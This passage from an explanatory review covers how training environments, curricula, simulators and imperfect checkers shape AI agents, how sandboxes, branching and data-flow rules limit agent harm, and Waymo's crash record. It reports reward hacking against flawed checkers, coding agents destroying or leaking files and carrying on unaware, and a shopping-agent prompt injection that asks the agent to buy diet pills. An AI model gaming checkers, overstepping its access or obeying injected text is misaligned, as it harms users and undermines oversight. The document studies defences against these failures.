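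Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones gave scores between 23.8% and 25.9%, which is worse than no filter. Removing both the problems the model always failed and those it always solved raised the average score, but removing either group alone lowered it, which is a little suspicious. Some of these differences may be chance, especially as one of the five tests was so short that its scores moved in steps of 3.3 points. A larger model also improved with filtering, from 39.6% to 41.8%.

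Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that training on the hardest tenth of their examples produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy examples. This differs less from the findings above than it first appears, because the hard examples, which were those the model failed most often, continued to give mixed results throughout training, while the easy ones soon gave only successes. If developers can choose the examples only once, it makes sense to choose some that are too hard for the model at the start, because the model will improve.

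A fixed label of "easy" or "hard" doesn't hold for every model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) gave a second model 15,470 problems that a first model did not always solve, and about 32% of them changed category between never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Difficulty also depends on the length limit for answers, since a model that runs out of space fails even if it was on the right track.

In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes its own questions and keeps those it answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. One model kept only 13% of its questions. The filter also removed some defective questions, because many of those the model always failed had flaws, such as two documents giving conflicting values for the same fact.

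Mixed results are necessary for this kind of learning but don't guarantee it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 problems on which a model improved slowly. All had produced some mixed groups of eight, and 35 had produced at least as many as the average learnable problem. The model had results to learn from, but for some reason it did not benefit much.

### Does it help to start with easy tasks?

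If a learner can't solve any of the tasks that matter, developers can start with easier ones. Researchers call an ordered series of tasks a curriculum. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) gives an example using Sudoku puzzles presented as pictures, divided into three sets by difficulty. When a model trained directly on the hardest set, every attempt was wrong in 99.7% of its groups of attempts, and making the groups larger did not help. When the model trained on the two easier sets first, the share of groups that were all right or all wrong on the hardest set fell to 54.7%, though it was still 86.8% for that set's hardest puzzles.

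Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, examined how such a rescue works. They gave a small model a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught it nothing. Three more elaborate methods also failed. Two of them reward useful intermediate steps, but they score a step by how often attempts succeed after it, and no attempt succeeded. Unlike the checker that rewards blocks of five choices, they cannot identify a good first step until some attempts succeed.

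Prakash and Buvanesh then made half the training examples smaller networks, with five branches of five points, and changed nothing else. The model learned to solve the large networks too. Much of the skill carried over from the smaller networks, since a model trained only on those solved about 65% of the large ones.

Making the examples even easier did not help. On networks with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, and on networks with branches only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly. Both shortcuts earned full reward on the easy networks and failed on the large ones. Training on a mix of all the sizes worked, which helps developers who can't tell in advance which easy tasks teach the right method.

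Adding easy tasks can also hinder learning. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a mix of 256 mathematics problems that it almost never solved and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model at first improved faster on the hard problems than it did when trained on them alone, but it then levelled off at a lower level of performance. They attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving whatever already earns reward while progress elsewhere stalls. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning considerably. A closely related one did less harm, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped.

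This may explain why the two studies differ. The same search method solves a star-shaped network of any size, whereas two mathematics problems may have very little in common.

Qu and colleagues had more success when they made the hard problems themselves easier. They gave the model the opening of a correct solution to continue, so that it started closer to the goal, and also trained it on the same problems without help. After this training, the model could solve about 10% more of the hard problems without the opening than it could after ordinary training.

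This benefit can easily disappear. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the opening without restating or reworking it, the training task became easier, but the model learned less that it could use elsewhere. It did better on problems with an opening and worse on problems without one. The researchers suggest that reworking the opening teaches the model to reach a similar point unaided.

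The order of training tasks seems to matter less than whether some of them are easy enough for the model to solve. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained several models on logic puzzles and arithmetic word problems, giving each curriculum the same number of updates. Ordering the problems from easy to hard worked no better than drawing them at random from the same range of difficulty. One small model trained on arithmetic problems of one to five steps and was then tested on problems of 11 to 18 steps. Its accuracy on the longer problems rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with the curriculum. Mordig and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently, and that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final score.

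Other results vary with the task. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an easy-to-hard order gave the best accuracy on Sudoku, 20.5% against 16.4% for random order. It gave the worst accuracy on programming, 58.0% against 60.7%, and a mixed schedule beat both on a set of synthetic mathematics problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a curriculum was 2.5 to 3 times as efficient as training only on hard examples of a block-stacking puzzle, but this figure counts only the hard examples used. Both methods used 12,800 examples in total, so the curriculum saves money mainly where hard examples cost more than easy ones.

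A curriculum helps most when the learner would otherwise never solve the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that, after curriculum training, a model could solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. If a random mixture already contains tasks that the learner sometimes solves, there is much less reason to expect the order of tasks to matter.

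### Does general intelligence need a special environment?

These experiments each teach a model a particular skill. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked more broadly whether many different training environments would lead a powerful learner towards general intelligence, or only a few special ones. He called these the easy paths hypothesis and the hard paths hypothesis. An environment might reward general intelligence and still fail to produce it, because training improves a system in small steps and can get stuck at a narrow skill that works well enough.

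Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. People had expected chess, Go and the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the programs built to play each one could do little else. Human evolution is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, even though nobody designed our ancestors' surroundings to make them intelligent. Only intelligent creatures can ask how their intelligence evolved, so they will always find an environment that produced intelligence in their past, however rare such environments are. Ngo suspected that most animals, even if they had brains as large as ours that used no extra energy, would evolve better narrow skills and never develop advanced mathematics.

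One critic replied that environments were not what held AI back, because the lack of a good simulator had never been the obstacle to mastering Go, and researchers still had plenty of unsolved games. Ngo answered that he was mainly thinking of the coming decades, and of whether better environments could bring much faster progress towards general intelligence. Another critic thought the obstacle was model design. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model released that year, had already learned many human concepts by predicting text, so a better-designed model might learn reasoning from the same text.

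GPT-3 also changed some minds about the hypothesis. One researcher, who had expected general AI to take longer partly because of hard paths, shortened his forecast after seeing how many tasks the model could handle. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but doubted that predicting text would be enough for reasoning.

Since then, general-purpose language models have made the strong version of the hard paths hypothesis less plausible. Human text turned out to be a very good training environment, though nobody had written it for that purpose. Developers now also build environments specifically for agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work in software, games, research, robotics and other areas. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed set of examples becomes too easy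 as a model improves, whereas an environment can adapt. The critic of 2020 had wondered whether researchers would ever have so much computing power that finding useful tasks became their main problem. That no longer seems far-fetched, since researchers now use models to produce tasks in bulk. Li and colleagues add that the field still lacks a scientific account of which environments produce which abilities.

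### Simulated environments

A language model can also simulate the environment. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) invents the tasks and plays the user, the tools and the checker. At the easiest levels, the agent being trained has few tools, detailed instructions and an expert user who makes clear requests. The difficulty rises when the agent's average reward is high and falls when it is low. On a test of using tools over several turns of conversation, this training raised one model's score from zero to 7.9%, while none of the rival methods reached more than about 1%.

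Tang and colleagues do not require the simulation to be factually accurate. If an agent asks a simulated service about the weather in Seattle, a wrong temperature does little harm, because the agent is learning to choose the right tool, supply the right city and read the reply.

The most detailed study of this approach is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which Alibaba's Qwen team published in June. Its simulator is a language model trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps. The simulator takes a description of the setting, everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action. It then writes what the environment would return, such as an error message, a page of search results or a text description of the next screen.

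The simulation is far from perfect. Another model compared its output with real responses and gave it 58.7 out of 100 overall, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. The simulation scored only 37.8 on web search, where accurate results are hard to produce because they depend on constantly changing facts.

The Qwen team avoided this problem by inventing the facts. It built 1,000 fictional settings, each based on a table of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. The agent could not answer from memory, because the answers existed only in these tables, and it was less likely to mistake an invented fact for a real one. The team also told the simulator to give only partial information in search results, so the agent had to open pages and combine several sources.

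The team trained the same 35-billion-parameter model once with simulated search and once with a live search engine. It tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require filling in tables with information from the real web. The score combines how many of the required entries the agent found with how many of its entries were right. Within the first 60 training steps, the score rose from 34.0% to 50.3% with simulated search and to 45.6% with live search.

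Both agents cut their searches from about five per task to 3.5, but they learned different habits for opening pages. The agent trained with simulated search went from opening 2.5 pages per task to four, while the one trained with live search opened only 1.5. Real search results often contained enough information to answer the training questions, so the live-search agent had little reason to look further.

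This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful search skills without using the real web, but weaker evidence that simulation is better in itself. The two agents can't have trained on the same questions, since a live search engine has no information about invented smartphones, and only the simulator was designed to withhold information. Harder questions on a live search engine might have produced the same habits. The comparison also covers only the start of training.

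A second experiment compared a plain simulator with one given extra instructions to create difficulties by returning occasional errors, splitting results over several pages, leaving out intermediate results or completing only part of a batch of operations. Tool Decathlon and MCPMark test agents on multi-step tasks with real software tools.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
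| Plain simulation | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with added instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Plain simulation barely helped, while the version with deliberate difficulties produced clear gains. But the added instructions that made the tasks harder also gave the simulator hidden details, such as the contents of databases and the final state that counted as success. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the failure of plain simulation to a lack of such grounding. An experiment that kept these details and removed only the errors and omissions would show how much the difficulties contributed.

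Simulator quality also mattered in another experiment. Agents trained on 4,000 simulated office and computing tasks improved by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two tests. When a general-purpose model was the simulator instead, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other did not improve.

A simulated environment is easier in the sense that mistakes do no harm and developers can control what happens. In the Qwen experiments, researchers used that control to make the tasks more demanding. Agents might still fail under real conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

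### When the checker makes mistakes

The learning-signal arithmetic assumes that the checker is always right. Ding and Wang derive a limit on how far the reward that a checker reports can differ from the true reward. Let V be the distribution of outcomes according to the checker, V* the true distribution, and R(x) the reward for outcome x, which always lies between −C and C. The gap between the average measured reward and the average true reward is

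|Σ R(x)(V(x) − V*(x))| ≤ C Σ |V(x) − V*(x)|.

The sum on the right is twice the total variation distance, TV, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, so the gap is at most 2C × TV. Suppose also that the KL divergence of V from V* is at most ε. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then says that TV is at most √(ε/2), which gives

gap ≤ 2C√(ε/2) = C√(2ε).

If C is 1 and ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2, so a system with an average measured reward of 0.9 has a true average of at least 0.7. Halving the limit requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value, here 0.005. The limit is tighter when rewards are 0 or 1, because subtracting ½ from every reward reduces C to ½ without changing the gap. An ε of 0.02 then allows a gap of at most 0.1.

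The inequality limits how large the gap can be, but the gap may be much smaller or even zero. It therefore doesn't show that there is a "floor", as Ding and Wang call this result, or support their conclusion that the checker's errors, more than the amount of training, determine how much a system can gain. The bound can also be useless when the checker is nearly right. If a system never succeeds but the checker accepts 1% of its attempts, the gap is only 0.01, yet ε is infinite, because the checker reports an outcome whose true probability is zero. And ε can change during training, as the system starts to produce attempts unlike those used to test the checker.

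A checker's random errors are fairly harmless if developers know how common they are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the checker accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. One correction replaces each reported reward r with (r − 0.1)/0.7. An accepted answer then earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14, so right answers earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0. On six mathematics tests, models trained with this correction did almost as well as those trained with a perfect checker.

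Without a correction, the same error rates do far more damage on hard tasks. About 89% of the answers that this checker accepts are right if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 7% are right if it succeeds 1% of the time. On a task that the model never solves, 57% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one that the checker accepts, so a difficulty filter might keep the task even though the model could learn nothing from it. This is another reason to prefer tasks within the model's reach.

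Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to repeat them, which is a form of reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research review, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will work in training. The review found no training studies of checkers for agents that use tools over many steps. For these agents, which act most freely, the only evidence comes from audits of the checkers.

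## Why might an easier environment also make AI systems safer?

A mistake that would only waste some computing time in a simulated training environment can cost somebody money when an agent makes it at work. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps with a company's taxes. If it only reads the accounts and estimates last quarter's revenue, a mistake produces a wrong number that somebody can correct. If it also edits the accounts and files the return, a mistake can lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

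Ang and colleagues describe the value of automation as its benefits minus its costs. The benefits build up slowly over many successes, but a single failure can outweigh all of them. People will therefore keep agents away from important work while a catastrophe remains plausible, even if the average result improves. They conclude that the environment should both "amplify capability" and "bound risk". This is the fullest argument that changes to the environment can improve both capability and safety.

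An environment could reduce harm in four ways. It could contain fewer kinds of situations, so developers can test a larger share of them. It could let people undo an agent's actions, or limit what those actions can affect. It could also show its state clearly, so people notice errors early. Each of these stops working under different conditions.

### Fewer situations to test

Suppose developers can run 3,000 tests. If the system will meet 1,000 kinds of situation, each kind gets three tests, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). If there are only ten kinds, each gets 300 tests, and 300 successes rule out a failure rate much above 1%.

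Robbins gives the example of Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice pattern suggests a cardiac arrest. It has one kind of input and two possible outputs, so Robbins can go through every case. The worst case is a missed cardiac arrest, which Robbins thinks leaves the patient no worse off than without the program. Nobody could go through every case for a robot that talked to patients arriving at a hospital and decided who should wait.

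Even the short list for Cortis omits the possibility that an operator who has come to rely on the program might take its silence as reassurance. A single item on a list can also hide variety, and testing helps only with the differences that somebody thought to test. Programs that classify photographs of moles seem as narrow as Cortis, but their developers trained them mostly on fair skin, and they do poorly on darker skin.

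### Actions that can be undone

Nobody can list every situation an agent might meet in a company's database, but branching lets the agent make its mistakes on a separate copy of the data. The agent or its user later keeps or discards that copy. To save space, the copy shares all unchanged data with the original.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a shop's customer records. The agent creates a branch before adding the new column and another before filling it in. Tests then show that nearly every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent goes back to the earlier branch and tries different thresholds. The shop's main records do not change until a version passes the tests.

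Branching can also make an agent more capable by letting it safely try several approaches and choose the best. Ang, Durand and colleagues cite a result from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in which searching a tree of alternatives raised the success rate from 3.4% to 30.6%.

Databases cannot yet support branching on the scale that such searches need. *BranchBench* simulates five kinds of work, including software development, data cleaning and tree search, with a two-hour limit for each. None of the six systems tested completed all five. The database Dolt finished three, but it completed only 170 of the 1,000 steps in a tree search, and Neon completed 33. Neon gives each branch its own computer, which keeps reads fast but makes branches slow to create, and its cloud service allows only 20 active branches at once. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads slow down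 as branches and changes accumulate, in some cases becoming thousands of times slower than Neon's.

Some of the other failures had commercial causes. One provider withdrew the researchers' access during the experiments, and another limited how often they could send requests. The results are more discouraging for large searches than for safety, because protecting the original data may take only one copy per task.

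A branch must include everything the agent's work depends on. If the agent copies a database but not the program connected to it, the program may keep using outdated information about the database. If the agent copies only the program, the agent's experimental changes end up in the real database. Ang and colleagues are developing a tool that copies a program's memory and files together. In preliminary tests, it saved a gigabyte of both in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for existing software.

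A copy of the system cannot reverse anything that has already been sent outside it. For example, an agent can discard a draft tax return, but it cannot remove a filed return from the tax office's records. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services would have to offer versions of their own, or agents would have to practise on simulations of those services.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss or exposure, and only 31% were easy to fix. Restoring files does not make a leaked password secret again, for instance. People mostly report serious incidents, so these percentages are a poor measure of how often agents cause damage in ordinary use.

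### Noticing errors early

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if somebody notices it. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to the earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

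Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one tool meant to tidy up code also deleted the documentation. With the ordinary file system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and consulted the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11, although nobody had told it to look for any.

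In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and thought they were normal. One script copied a program to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the job. The user could still reject the changes, because YoloFS had not yet applied them to the real files. Agents in the desktop experiments described earlier also read back wrong results and accepted them.

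These were very small projects, with at most 41 lines of code. In a large project, the list of changed files could be too long to review carefully. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. The environment therefore made the agent safer and easier to supervise, but barely more capable at routine work.

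### Sandboxes and approval fatigue

Developers have usually limited coding agents by making them ask permission before acting. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that this can cause approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving.

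Anthropic's alternative was a sandbox that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send private files out, and without the file limit, it could undermine the network limit. The agent asks for permission only when it needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

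Fewer prompts could give an agent more autonomy and also improve oversight. Suppose an agent used to ask 100 questions a day and now asks 16. A developer who spends ten minutes a day answering them can give each one about 37 seconds instead of six. The remaining questions also concern attempts to go outside the sandbox, which are more likely to deserve attention.

The 84% figure doesn't show that either benefit occurred, because giving an agent permission to do anything would eliminate the prompts entirely. Anthropic did not publish how much harm the sandbox prevented, how much more work the agents completed, or whether people examined the remaining prompts more carefully. Greater autonomy might also lead people to use agents more, which could offset a lower rate of harm.

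There is better evidence that people approve actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%.

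Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes in the code were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive types of action without close review, which is consistent with clear information helping. But the developers were reporting their own habits, and the survey did not test whether fewer prompts would have made them more careful.

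In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

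The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions, by 20 percentage points, than the group that decided every case. People using the rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then tended to say yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

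Yan's experiment shows that people don't necessarily use the attention they save on some decisions to make better ones elsewhere. It does not refute the case for sandboxes, because eighteen questions may be too few to tire anyone and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

Unlike a standing rule to "ask", a sandbox limits the agent without anyone having to make a good decision each time. But Anthropic's documentation states that isolation reduces the impact of a security breach without eliminating the risk. An agent can still damage any file it has permission to change and, if it has network access, leak anything it can read. Claude Code's basic sandbox also covers only some of the agent's tools, so Anthropic recommends stronger isolation for unsupervised work.

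Other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, also approve actions automatically inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such designs, points out that this works only if someone sets the boundary correctly. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes prevented agents from running tests or building programs, and repeated requests to work outside the sandbox led users to switch it off. A limit that makes the agent's task harder can therefore end up providing no protection.

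### Rules about where information may go

A sandbox can stop an agent from opening a folder, but many tasks require access to sensitive data. In those cases, what the agent does with the data matters more. Ang and colleagues propose data-flow rules, which specify where information may go and in what form.

Their tax agent reads credit-card receipts and enters the deductible ones in a table of business expenses. To protect privacy, it may release only totals that combine several users' receipts. Every expense must come from a real receipt, so the agent cannot make up a purchase, such as a Porsche. The agent must also obey tax law, which in this example limits the deduction for a meal to half its cost.

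The database enforces these rules. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes software that rewrites each database request so that it also checks which stored records contribute to the result. If the agent tries to deduct the full price of a steak dinner, the database rejects the entry. In tests on five database systems, the checks added almost no running time.

Developers could instead ask a language model to judge whether a request breaks a rule. Ang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 standard database queries, using simple rules such as a maximum average quantity. The models scored only 0.4 on F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that are reported. A perfect judge would score 1.

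The comparison put the models at a slight disadvantage because they were given only each query and the first 100 rows of its result, which may not be enough to work out an average over a large table. Newer models, or models that could run the calculation themselves, might do much better. But it would still make little sense to have a model estimate something the database can calculate exactly.

The database's guarantee covers only the rule as written. If somebody has recorded a meal as office supplies, the limit on meals does not apply. The rules also apply to each query separately. Suppose the agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, and then for the same total without one employee. Both answers comply with the privacy rule, but the difference between them reveals what that employee spent.

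Blocking a forbidden action also leaves the agent's task unfinished, so *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether data-flow rules could make agents more successful as well as safer. In one task, a user wants to reorder a shirt. While searching the user's emails for a verification code, the agent finds an advertisement containing an instruction to buy diet pills too. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The data-flow rule allows the agent to buy only the shirt in the user's order history, so the environment blocks the diet pill purchase and returns an explanation.

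The researchers compared three responses to a broken rule on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks. All three reduced successful attacks to about zero, but they affected the agent's work very differently.

| Response when the agent breaks a rule | Change in task success, compared with no rules |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points |
| Block the action and give a general warning | −10.5 points |
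| Block the action, explain the violation and name the permitted data | +6.5 points |

This is the most direct evidence that one change to the environment can improve both safety and capability, though the two don't have to improve together. The rules protected the user in every case, but the agent completed more tasks only when it also received clear feedback.

The conditions were favourable, however. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote rules for each task, with examples that the researchers had corrected by hand, and the researchers checked the rules against the benchmark's requirements. Ordinary requests don't come with such rules. The feedback also identified the data the agent should use, so some of the improvement may have come from this hint about the right answer. On another benchmark, overly strict rules made one model complete fewer tasks. Summers and colleagues note that existing benchmarks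 test a narrow idea of safety, mostly concerning individual actions.

### What must people know before they enclose a machine?

People need to know what a machine might do to set suitable limits on it, so Robbins requires knowledge of its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Not all five have to be narrow, since a machine like AlphaGo, with only harmless outputs, can safely accept almost any input.

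A general-purpose language model does not by itself meet Robbins's condition. It accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text, including commands for other software. It has no single function, and outsiders usually know little about its training data. Robbins had similar complaints about a much simpler product, Amazon's Echo speaker. In 2018, an Echo mistook parts of a couple's private conversation for commands and sent a recording to one of the husband's employees. Customers could not know which combinations of sounds would make it do that.

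The model is only one part of an agent, though. Robbins argues that people should judge a driverless car as a whole, as well as its components, because passengers and pedestrians deal with the whole car. By the same reasoning, they should judge an agent together with its environment. A company that uses an agent only to handle refunds has given it a function. A sandbox sets boundaries, and a short list of permitted actions restricts the outputs. The inputs are harder to restrict because customers can write anything. Changing the environment also reveals nothing about the training data. A refund agent restricted in this way still meets much of Robbins's condition, while a personal assistant with access to someone's emails, files and bank account meets very little of it.

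Some outputs also still have effects after they leave the enclosure. A coding agent may work in a well-designed sandbox, but people will run the program it writes outside that sandbox, and they then depend on having reviewed the code properly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

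## What have driverless cars in restricted areas shown?

Developers of driverless cars make the car's work easier mainly by choosing where and when it drives. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files, but driverless cars must eventually be tested on real streets, where a collision can't be undone, even if developers also simulate traffic. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has carried paying passengers within such limits since 2020. No other real-world test of the claim about easier environments has run for so long on such a scale.

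### Where the cars may drive

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, explains the standard scale of automation in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do the same under all conditions, but none exists yet.

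Waymo maps the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in an area before it opens service there, so the car has to detect only what has changed and what is moving. The company also excludes conditions it is not ready for, which for years included freeways. A restricted area is also easier to test, because developers can drive every street many times before carrying passengers, which they could not do for every road in the country. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a new city as trials on a closed course followed by phased testing on public roads.

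This is a milder kind of enveloping than in Floridi's car factories, since Waymo mostly selects existing streets and adds a map.

Regulators set some of the limits on where driverless cars operate. Until November 2025, California allowed Waymo to operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then approved a larger area, but Waymo gave no timetable for serving the new parts. A company's permitted area can therefore be much larger than the area it serves.

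### From Phoenix to 15 cities

In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and 11 years later it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024. Expansion then became much faster. In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November it was in 15.

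Mileage has grown even faster. Waymo (2023) announced in early 2023 that its cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver. The total reached 56.7 million by January 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. About 50 million of those miles were added in the last three months, nearly as many as the entire total through January 2025.

The permitted conditions have widened too. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was preparing them for snow. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

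We would expect this quickening pace if skills learned in one city carried over to the next. But by then Waymo also had more money, better machine-learning methods and more cooperative regulators, and nobody knows how much each contributed. The approach is also hard to call fast if its first 11 years are counted.

### How often do the cars crash?

Waymo's researchers produced the newest comparison with human drivers, which covers all 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They built the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same places, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used and leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. They also raised the human injury figure, because about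 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

On this basis, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, or 82% fewer. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
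| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports from several driverless-car companies and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the automated car about eight times as often as it ran into them.

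The numbers are small for the most serious injuries. Waymo had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with the 58 predicted from the benchmark. The company accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

An earlier version of the analysis, also by Waymo's own team, went through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

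IIHS made an independent comparison using an older, smaller dataset. Its researchers read the reports that driverless-car companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the crashes qualified, because companies had to report incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

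The overall reduction of 68% is based on only 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin figures measure different things, but the later one gives some reason to think that the poor early result was due to the small sample.

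Driverless taxis are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Jang found that the taxi had no passenger in about half of the driverless crashes, and calculated that this accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. To address this, Waymo counts crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. These crashes were also 82% less common, so empty seats cannot explain most of the benefit.

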